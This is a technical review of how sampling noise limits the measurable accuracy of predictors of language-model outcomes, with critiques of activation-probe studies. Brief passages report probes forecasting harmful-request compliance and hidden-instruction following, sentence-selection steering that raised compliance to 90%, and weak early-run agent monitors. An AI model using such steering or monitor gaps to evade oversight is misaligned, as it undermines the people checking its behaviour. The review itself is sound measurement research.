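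They also show that the replacement does not always help. Suppose a model chooses among four equally likely texts. One consists of the word "no", and the other three begin with "yes" and differ in the second word. The sum of token surprises is two bits on every rollout. The entropy of the first word is 0.811 bits, and the second word adds 1.585 bits after "yes" and nothing after "no". The replacement therefore gives 2.396 bits for the "yes" texts and 0.811 bits for "no". Its average is still two bits, but it now varies between rollouts.

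High entropy over texts may reflect only varied wording. To estimate the distribution of outcomes, a researcher could sample several chains of reasoning and average the probabilities of the answer letters at the end of each, instead of counting the sampled letters. This helps only if those probabilities are often spread over more than one letter. Bahuguna examined samples in which the Qwen model's answer differed from its usual answer to the same question. Even in these samples, the median odds of the chosen letter against the next most likely letter were at least 780 million to one. Averaging the probabilities would have given nearly the same result as counting letters, because almost all of the variation in answers came from differences in the sampled reasoning.

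### Bracket the answer

Since every estimate of the accuracy ceiling has some bias, it is safest to use several with different biases and check whether they support the same conclusion. Inoshita did this for classifiers that predict which emotion a person will see in a text. The mathematics is the same because a randomly chosen annotator corresponds to the sampler and an annotator's label corresponds to a rollout. However, the data are much sparser than most sets of rollouts, with an average of 3.4 annotators per text in the main dataset, GoEmotions.

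One estimate of the error floor treated the observed label shares as the true probabilities, which makes the floor too low. NSB, a Bayesian method designed for small samples and named after its inventors' initials, provided the upper end of the range. A third method fell between them. It estimates from all the texts together how often labels are unanimous or divided, then uses that pattern to interpret the few labels on each text. Three matching labels on a text are stronger evidence of real agreement in a dataset where most texts are clear-cut than in one where most are ambiguous.

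With seven emotion categories, estimates of the error floor ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%. A widely used classifier had an error rate of 38.8%, which leaves considerable room to improve under the lowest estimate but none under the highest.

Inoshita also calculated what share of the classifier's error no predictor could remove. To avoid circular reasoning, Inoshita estimated this error floor from one half of the annotators and scored the classifier on the other half. Some versions of the calculation also tried to subtract careless labelling, which otherwise looks like real ambiguity and raises the floor. The share ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 across versions, so whether the classifier looked saturated depended on the choice of estimator. Inoshita accepted a claim only if it held for the most cautious estimator and at the cautious end of the confidence interval. The only claim that met this standard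 was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error was irreducible.

Researchers can narrow such a range by sampling more rollouts from the language model. More annotators had a similar effect in Inoshita's data, where the range was about 5 points wide in a dataset with 8.5 annotators per text and 10 points wide in a four-category version of GoEmotions.

Learning the pattern across all items has also worked for language models. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, sampled a small Qwen model 128 times on each of 1,023 mathematics problems and inferred the distribution of its true success rates. From this they predicted how well two later evaluations would agree on which problems were "difficult", meaning that the model solved them no more than about 10% of the time. They recorded the predictions before running the evaluations. With 40 samples per problem,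 the predicted overlap between the two sets of difficult problems was 0.81 and the measured overlap was 0.85. With 64 samples, the predicted overlap was 0.84 and the measured overlap was 0.87. Both measured values were inside the stated intervals. For yes/no outcomes, averaging the larger of p and 1 − p over an inferred distribution of this kind estimates the accuracy ceiling.

The same study suggests that a few rollouts are not enough to reliably sort prompts into groups such as "settled" and "uncertain". The calculated overlap between two evaluations was 0.63 with 8 rollouts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 took about 40 rollouts, and reaching 0.90 would take a projected 242. Pooling the rollouts also produced more overlap than combining separate verdicts. The overlap was 0.88 when Chakma and colleagues used all 128 rollouts to make one decision per problem, compared with 0.79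 when they split the same number into four blocks and required all four to agree.

### When the target is an estimated rate

Some predictors forecast the rate at which an outcome occurs, and even a perfect forecast will usually differ from the share observed in M rollouts. For a yes/no outcome with true probability p and a forecast of r,

expected squared error = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)/M

The second term comes from the sampler. With ten rollouts of a 50/50 outcome, it is 0.025, and a perfect forecaster has a mean absolute error of 0.12.

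Subtracting f(1 − f)/(M − 1) from the squared error on each prompt, where f is the observed share, and then averaging over prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the average (r − p)². Corrected values for individual prompts can be negative, and should stay negative until they have been averaged. Absolute error has no correction this simple, which is a good reason to prefer squared error when the target is an estimated rate.

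The noise also limits R², the share of variance in the observed rates that a forecast explains. For averages over K rollouts,

R² ceiling = Var(p) / (Var(p) + average of p(1 − p) / K)

If the true probabilities p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12 and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6, so the ceiling for averages of K runs is K/(K + 2). That is 0.33 for single runs, 0.71 for averages of five and 0.83 for averages of ten. The ceiling is lower when the prompts have similar probabilities, because there is less real variation to explain.

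Ceilings can be very low. *Vision Is Not Overhead* (2026) covers a way to speed up image-reading models by drafting several tokens at once and then checking how many can be kept. The number kept varies widely between rounds, even at the same entropy, so the estimated R² ceilings for predictors that use only entropy were 0.11, 0.14 and 0.19 on three tasks. An entropy-only predictor with an R² of 0.10 on the first task would be close to the best possible.

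### Split-half agreement and the noise ceiling

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they test models of brain activity, because recordings of the same brain's response to the same picture differ. Their usual solution also works for rollouts, even when the outcome isn't yes or no. For each prompt, a researcher splits the rollouts into two halves and averages each half. The split-half agreement r is the correlation between the two sets of averages across prompts.

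Each half contains only half of the data, so r understates how reliable the full averages are. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

R = 2r / (1 + r)

The noise ceiling for correlations with the full averages is √R. The square root is needed because r is a correlation between two noisy measurements, whereas a perfect predictor has no sampling noise. With ten rollouts per prompt and probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the halves correlate at 0.71. The formula then gives R = 0.83, which matches the R² ceiling calculated directly, so the noise ceiling is √0.83, or 0.91.

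The split-half correlation can be negative by chance when there is little real variation. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* sets the ceiling to zero in that case. The forecast may also be noisy, for instance if it comes from a few rollouts of a smaller model. To account for this, *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs* multiplies the reliability of the prediction by that of the target before taking the square root. If both reliabilities are 0.83, the ceiling is 0.83 instead of 0.91.

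The differences between the halves determine what counts as noise. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, studied whether one can predict which problems a language model will get better at during further training. The study evaluated 18 models that different groups had trained from two small base models, using different methods. It focused on mathematics problems that the base models rarely solved, sampled 64 solutions per problem from each trained model, and measured the gain in success rate. The halves were groups of training runs, so the noise ceiling of about 0.9 applies to the average gain over several runs.

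Variation between training runs lowers that ceiling far more than sampling noise does. Differences between problems that all runs shared accounted for 28% of the variance in a single run's gains for one base model and 36% for the other. Sampling noise accounted for 5% and 7%, and the remaining 67% and 57% were specific to the run. This run-specific variation can't be predicted from the base model alone, but could in principle be predicted by examining the trained model. In forecasts of one particular run's gains, sampling noise alone would limit the correlation to about 0.97.

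Duan used the ceiling to interpret a modest correlation. The best advance signal for the first base model was a larger model's success rate, which had a correlation of 0.52 with the average gain. The noise ceiling on those problems was 0.95, so the signal explained 0.52² / 0.95² ≈ 30% of the explainable variance. Because the ceiling was so high, noise in the target could not account for most of the gap between 0.52 and a perfect correlation.

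The halves must also be independent. Duan's study calculated every gain by subtracting the same estimate of the base model's success rate, so an error in that estimate shifted both halves in the same direction and made them agree too closely. Using a separate estimate for each half lowered the ceilings from 0.89 and 0.90 to 0.80 and 0.84. Rollout studies run the same risk if they select prompts using samples that also appear in one of the halves.

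### How much of a real score is sampling noise?

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the sampler's contribution in code generation. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each version. They used the site's own software to mark each of the 15,840 programs as passing or failing.

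If the problems are treated as a sample from a larger population, output sampling contributed only 6.4% of the variance of a five-run score for the median model, and the choice of problems contributed the rest. On average, 79.7% of problems had the same result on all five runs. The share of problems whose result was certain could be lower, since a problem with a 95% chance of passing gives five identical results 77% of the time.

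For the median model, differences between problems made up 74.4% of the variance of single runs, which is also the R² ceiling for forecasting whether a single run will pass. With five-run averages, the ceiling rises to 93.6%, which matches the 6.4% of variance due to sampling. For a model with the median value, the accuracy ceiling for a single run is at least 87%. The variance of a yes/no result is at most 0.25, so the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing a given problem, is at most 0.256 × 0.25 = 0.064. Two runs therefore disagree on at most 12.8% of problems, and the best possible guess about a single run is wrong no more often than that.

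These figures come from runs at a temperature of 0.3 (for the models that accepted the setting) on problems that most models solved either nearly always or almost never. Zhou and colleagues caution that a higher temperature or a test with more problems of medium difficulty would increase the sampler's share.

Repeating runs doesn't reduce the variation between problems, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Measuring how much of the variation comes from the sampler requires at least two runs per problem, and two or three were nearly as good as five. Estimating the accuracy ceiling usually takes more runs because the largest share is biased.

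Sampling noise matters more when forecasting the difference between two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so much of the variation between questions cancels, but the variation from random sampling does not. Sampling was typically the larger source of noise. On the mathematics test MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of questions was usually less than half of that from sampling. A forecast of which of two models will do better on a question therefore tends to have a lower ceiling than a forecast of how either will do alone.

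### A checklist for reporting a ceiling

- Define the outcomes, including what happens to rollouts with no readable answer. In Bahuguna's study, 33 of 65 samples on one question had none, and counting them as votes changed whether voting appeared to help.
- Give the number of prompts, the number of rollouts per prompt, the decoding settings and the prefix from which the rollouts start.
- Say whether the ceiling is for single runs, average rates or majority answers, and score the predictor on the same target.
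- Report an estimate that tends to be too high beside one that tends to be too low, and draw only conclusions that hold for both.
- Estimate the ceiling and score the predictor on separate rollouts.
- Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all runs as independent made intervals for new problems about half as wide as they should be.
- Name the sources of variation that count as noise, such as sampling, labelling errors or differences between training runs.
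- Include the score of a simple baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a task in which readily available information could account for nearly all of the predictable variation, so a probe could score close to the ceiling without having found anything new.

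## How close do predictors that read activations come to the ceiling?

Studies of activation-based predictors seldom report an accuracy ceiling. The main studies below report none, but several give enough figures to estimate one. These estimates suggest that predictors come close to the ceiling when forecasting the broad content of an answer, but fall well short of it when forecasting some choices between two behaviours. In other cases, the published figures don't show how close the predictors come.

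### Forecasts of the outcome distribution

Zur and colleagues used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations, to forecast outcome distributions on ten algebra word problems. They took one greedy answer per problem from Llama-3.2 3B Instruct and estimated the distributions with Forking Paths Analysis.

The probe on the model's own activations had a divergence of 0.11 from the estimated distributions. A second probe, on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, for the same text, had a divergence of 0.19. Putting all the probability on the majority answer gave 0.85, and giving every answer the same probability gave 1.53.

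Even a perfect forecast would not have scored zero, because the target was estimated from a limited number of rollouts. A distribution over K outcomes estimated from n rollouts diverges from the true one by about (K − 1)/(2n) nats on average. With five possible answers and the 30 completions that Bigelow and colleagues sampled per token, that is about 0.07 nats, or 0.10 bits, though it is less when one answer dominates. Zur and colleagues don't report the number of completions or the unit, but noise in the target could plausibly account for much of the 0.11.

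The probe may therefore be close to the floor, but on an easy version of the task, because its training and test positions came from the same ten solutions. The outcome distribution barely changes between most neighbouring tokens, so a probe that has learned the distributions at tokens 50 and 52 can do well at token 51. The probe could score much worse on a new problem.

A simpler classifier in the same study separated runs that ended in one answer from runs that ended in another by comparing their average activations. Its accuracy peaked at about 80%, near the end of the text. The final answer had probably appeared in the text by then, which would leave little to chance and put the ceiling close to 100%.

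*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* covers more models and prompts. The researchers sampled four open reasoning models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, at a temperature of 1. Three of the six tests used two-option questions, such as whether to take a small reward now or a larger one later. The other three checked whether the model's free-form answers complied with a harmful request, followed an instruction hidden in the input, or sided with a user whom other people had judged to be in the wrong. For each prompt, the researchers sampled ten responses, cut each one after every sentence, and sampled ten continuations from each cut, though an appendix lists 30 continuations for the smallest model. They trained a linear probe on 100 prompts per test and evaluated it on another 100.

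Depending on the model and the test, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both behaviours among the ten responses. The share of prompts with an uncertain outcome must be higher, since a prompt that produced the same behaviour ten times could still produce the other.

The probe's probability forecasts were off by an average of 0.2 to 0.3 on the two-option questions, and typically by 0.1 to 0.2 on the free-form tests. Random forecasts and constant forecasts of the average both did much worse. The probe correctly identified the more likely behaviour between 64% and 91% of the time.

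How much of this error comes from having only ten continuations per label? As calculated earlier, even a perfect forecast of a 50/50 outcome is off by 0.12 on average with ten rollouts, and the noise is smaller for any other probability. Noise of this kind cannot make the average absolute error smaller than the probe's true error, and it cannot add more than its own average size. So

measured error − 0.12 ≤ true error ≤ measured error

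A measured error of 0.25 on the two-option questions means the true error is at least 0.13, so noise in the labels accounts for at most about half of the measured error. On a free-form test, a measured error of 0.1 could come entirely from noise in the labels.

The labels also limit how accurately a forecaster can predict which behaviour is likelier. A prefix was labelled "likely" if more than half of its ten continuations showed the behaviour. A prefix with a true probability of 0.6 gets that label only 63% of the time. If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a forecaster who knew them exactly would be right about 88% of the time. The best result, 91% on refusals, is higher than that, so the true probabilities there were probably closer to 0 or 1. The worst result, 64%, leaves a lot of room for improvement unless nearly all the true probabilities were close to one half.

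Noisy labels also matter for individual examples. In one case, a model complied with a harmful request 70% of the time when its response began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time when it began "Alright, so I need to". If the opening word made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still appear about a quarter of the time with ten continuations per opening, and about 3% of the time with 30.

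The researchers acknowledge that their probes do not give an upper bound on performance. They have published their data, so anyone could estimate one by splitting the continuations into halves. Separate estimates for early and late sentences would be useful, because the overall figures include the final answer, where the behaviour is already visible in the text.

The best evidence that these probes can tell apart different runs of the same prompt comes from using them to steer the model. At each step, the researchers sampled ten candidate sentences and used slightly more complex probes to pick the one with the highest or lowest forecast. The smallest model normally complied with 70% of harmful requests, and choosing sentences this way lowered that to 29% or raised it to 90%. All ten candidates followed the same prompt and the same earlier text, so a probe that recognised only the type of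 prompt would have had no effect.

### Forecasts of success before the answer begins

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict, before a model generated anything, whether it would solve a problem. The largest model they tested, GPT-OSS-20B, has three levels of reasoning effort. They sampled it five times per problem at a temperature of 1. For two smaller Qwen mathematics models, they used a temperature of 0.7 and up to 50 samples.

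On 2,975 problems from AMC, a series of American school competitions, the rank correlation between the probe's forecasts and GPT-OSS-20B's success rates was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes information about success harder to extract from the activations.

The target changed as well, though. The model answered 60% of the problems correctly at low effort, 78% at medium and 84% at high, so many more problems must have been tied at or near a perfect success rate. A probe gives every problem a slightly different score and loses rank correlation wherever the target has ties. Take the extreme case in which the model always solves a share s of the problems and never solves the others. Even a probe that ranks every solved problem above every unsolved one then has a rank correlation of only

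√(3s(1 − s))

That limit is 0.85 at low effort, 0.72 at medium and 0.64 at high, so it falls by about the same proportion as the probe's scores. The real limits are different, because the model solves some problems only some of the time and there are only five samples. But a baseline that used only the words of the question also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, and a change in the activations cannot have caused that decline.

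For majority votes over five samples, the study reports that AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high. These are averages over three tests of very different sizes: MATH, the school-mathematics set GSM8K, and AIME 2025. Separate results for the three tests, and for AMC, are less uniform:

| Test | Problems | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
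| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

There was no decline on MATH. About four-fifths of the drop in the average comes from AIME, where the model got only two of the 30 problems wrong at high effort, so the 0.375 depends entirely on where the probe ranked those two. The decline on AMC is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test problems. It could still reflect a lower ceiling if the failures that remain at high effort are more random. The five samples per problem would allow a rough check of this.

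Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that the success of greedy outputs is generally easier to predict than that of majority votes, probably because greedy decoding removes noise. Greedy decoding does raise the ceiling, but the AUROCs of their linear probes do not support the general claim:

| Model | Greedy output | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.79 | 0.80 |
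| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Greedy outputs were easier to predict than majority votes for only one of the three models, and most of that difference comes from AIME, where greedy decoding solved two of 30 problems. On MATH, the same model's scores were 0.837 for greedy outputs and 0.838 for majority votes. A higher ceiling helps only a predictor that can get near it, and a greedy answer may depend on a difference between two tokens' probabilities that is too small for a probe to detect.

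A further claim that yes/no success is more predictable than the success rate is based on comparing AUROC with rank correlation, which use different scales. If a share s of the outcomes are successes, an AUROC of a is equivalent to a rank correlation of (a − 0.5) × √(12s(1 − s)). On AMC at low effort, the AUROC of 0.793 converts to a rank correlation of about 0.50, below the 0.58 for the success rate.

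### Forecasts of the answer's activations

In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) forecast the activations a model will have while it writes its answer. They sampled Qwen3.5-9B four times on each of 500,000 chat prompts, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. For each answer, they averaged one layer's activations over all the tokens, which gave a list of 4,096 numbers. Some of their predictors forecast the mean of this list over possible answers, and others forecast its whole distribution.

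The best predictor of the mean had an R² of 0.88 on new prompts from the same source. Without further training, it reached 0.76 on prompts known to elicit odd behaviour and 0.72 on an instruction-following test. The best linear predictor reached 0.78 on prompts from the original source.

The R² ceiling is below 1 because the mean of four answers is a noisy target. Let w be the variance between answers to the same prompt, divided by the variance between prompts. For a target that averages n answers,

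measured R² = R² against the exact means / (1 + w/n)

Two of the study's experiments can be used to estimate w. In both, He and Jiralerspong trained the same kind of predictor on eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts. Its R² was 0.8665 against means of 16 answers and 0.8562 against means of eight. If the extra noise in the smaller samples explains the whole difference, w is about 0.19. The linear predictor's scores in the same two experiments give 0.18.

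With w at 0.19, the ceiling for means of four answers is 1/(1 + 0.19/4) ≈ 0.95. The best predictor scored 0.88, about 92% of the most any predictor could achieve without knowing which answers would be sampled. For the activations of a single answer, the ceiling would be about 0.84.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to a ceiling, but the target is easy to predict. Averaging over a whole answer probably preserves its subject, language and format, which depend heavily on the prompt, and blurs the details that vary from run to run. Results were more modest in a test on labelled behaviours, such as deception. Probes that used the forecast activations did better than probes that used the prompt's activations in all four groups of behaviours, but some of the gains were small. The forecasts are calculated from the prompt's activations, so any gain must come from making better use of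 the same information, and training on 500,000 prompts helps the forecaster do that.

The forecasts of the whole distribution are harder to judge because He and Jiralerspong do not report the lowest possible energy score, although four answers per prompt are enough to estimate it without bias. This floor is half the average distance between two independent answers to the same prompt. On new prompts from the original source, the energy score was 0.0669 for a bell-curve forecast and 0.0675 for a more flexible generative network. On the other two sets of prompts, it ranged from 0.069 to 0.103.

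The forecasts were also too wide, with 1.3 to 2.0 times the variance of the real answers. A ratio of 1 is ideal only for a predictor that knows the mean exactly. One that is unsure of the mean should widen its forecast to allow for that, and the right ratio is then

1 + (squared error of the forecast mean) / (variance between answers to the same prompt)

With the same estimate of w, this comes to about 1.4 on prompts from the original source. The measured ratios there were 1.30 for the generative network and 1.53 for the bell curve, so most of the extra width seems justified by the information the predictors lacked.

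### Forecasts from another model's activations

A predictor can also read the activations of a different model that has processed the same text. He and Jiralerspong forecast Qwen3.5-9B's answer activations from those of the older Qwen2.5-7B and got an R² of 0.806, compared with 0.856 from Qwen3.5's own activations. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 0.819 and 0.846. The outside model did nearly as well, which seems to conflict with Zur and colleagues' finding that switching to another model raised the divergence by about 70%.

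Most of the conflict between the two results disappears when they are compared in the same terms, because R² measures how much a forecast explains and divergence measures how much it misses. After allowing for sampling noise, switching from Qwen3.5's activations to Qwen2.5's increased the unexplained variance by about 40%. Converting divergence to the share removed, the probe on Llama's own activations removed 93% of the uniform forecast's divergence, and the probe on Gemma's removed 88%. In both studies, another model's activations supplied most of the useful information but left noticeably more error than the model's own.

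In both studies the outside model was smaller than the target, so the remaining gap may come from its poorer representation of the text rather than from information that only the target has about its own plans. A larger outside model would be a fairer test.

### Do models decide before they reason?

*Therefore I am. I Think* used probes to predict tool calls by Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B from activations just before the first reasoning token. The probes had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The paper treats this as evidence that the models can choose an action before they reason.

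The researchers used the recommended generation settings and describe collecting reasoning traces for each benchmark, but no repeated sampling of the same prompt, which would show how settled the decisions were. A high AUROC leaves more room for chance than it seems to. Suppose a share u of the prompts are coin flips, and the rest are certain and split evenly between "tool" and "no tool". The best possible score misranks a pair only if both runs come from coin-flip prompts, and then only half the time, so

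AUROC ceiling = 1 − u²/2

A probe could reach an AUROC of 0.95 on a set of decisions even if 32% of them were coin flips, settled by random draws during the reasoning. It could reach 0.90 even if 45% were.

One control suggests that the decisions were more settled than that. When the researchers added an unrelated vector to the activations during generation, no decision changed in any model or benchmark. If the decisions had often varied between runs, some should have changed by chance, provided the new runs used fresh random draws. If the runs used greedy decoding, the control would provide no evidence about how much the decisions vary under sampling.

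AUROC dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and recovered later. On average, new text cannot lower the best achievable AUROC or the accuracy ceiling, so the dip is more likely due to the limits of the probes, each of which used one layer at one token. The paper suggests instead that reasoning may introduce uncertainty.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports scores so high that chance could have decided few of the answers. The study sampled five small Gemma and Qwen models at a temperature of 0.7 on four yes/no tasks. On the task of spotting anachronisms in statements, probes predicted the final answer before any reasoning with AUROCs between 0.988 and 1.000. By the formula above, even 0.988 allows at most about 15% coin flips, and 0.999 allows fewer than 5%. The probes were predicting the model's answer and not just the correct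 one, because the model with an AUROC of 1.000 was right only 87% of the time.

On a logic task, the AUROCs were between 0.69 and 0.88. Reasoning raised accuracy on this task for four of the five models, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models compute the answer while reasoning. That is plausible, but without repeated runs we cannot tell how much of the shortfall is due to unfinished computation and how much to chance.

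Han and colleagues question what a successful probe detects. On their logic puzzles, probes placed just before a wrong candidate predicted that candidate far better than they predicted the final answer. The same was true of a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose probes predicted the next candidate with 87% accuracy and the final answer with 24%, compared with about 19% from guessing.

Chance cannot explain the 24%, because the analysis included only runs that ended in the correct answer. A predictor that solved the puzzle would always be right about those runs, so the ceiling was 100%. Llama solved only 51% of the puzzles, so its final answers may have varied a good deal between runs, which would make the ceiling across all runs lower.

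The probes could detect a signal for the final answer. When Han and colleagues added an artificial one to the activations of Qwen3.5-4B, at a tenth of full strength, accuracy rose from about 22% to 32%. In another experiment, they copied the activations from just before one candidate to just before a different one. The next candidate changed accordingly in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they left the activations alone.

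This problem does not affect the probes that *Therefore I am. I Think* applied before the reasoning, because the tool call was still far away. It could well affect the near-perfect scores at the end of the reasoning, where the next token begins the model's action. The earlier Qwen3-8B results showed that, on MMLU questions, the final answer can be easier to read from activations than the next option, so researchers need to test both targets at the same position.

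### What a score shows without a ceiling

If a probe is right on 91% of many fresh runs, the ceiling is at least about 91%, but the probe may not have needed the activations to reach that score. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used probes to judge whether finished solutions by two Qwen3 models were correct. The probes had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for one model and 0.77 for the other.

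A high score also does not show that a predictor can distinguish between runs of the same prompt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but only 0.50 within each task, because all ten runs get the same prediction. On full benchmarks, where more than 99.9% of the pairs of runs that AUROC compares come from different tasks or models, a predictor of this kind reached 0.945.

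Such a predictor can still be useful for allocating computation. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each MATH problem to one of five models or effort levels, and matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. Deciding whether to stop a run in progress, however, requires distinguishing between runs of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate that stopping runs early is worthwhile only with a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. Early in a run, existing monitors, including probes on activations, scored 0.50 to 0.55.

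A low score may reflect randomness in the outcome rather than a bad probe or information missing from the activations. Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find the step at which a solution became unrecoverable, and no single probe did better than a rule based only on the solution's length. But their definition of that step depends on the rest of the solution. They point out that the correct answer may therefore still be random given only the steps so far, which are all the probe has.

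The scores of 0.50 to 0.55 for agents are ambiguous for the same reason. Before a run begins, every attempt by the same model at the same task has the same prefix and the same chance of failure, so the ceiling within a task is exactly 0.50. It rises only as random draws and the agent's environment make the runs diverge. An early score of 0.55 could be close to the ceiling, or the predictor could be missing most of the relevant information in the activations. To find out, researchers would have to restart agents many times from each of several partial runs and measure how much the chance of failure already differs between those partial runs.
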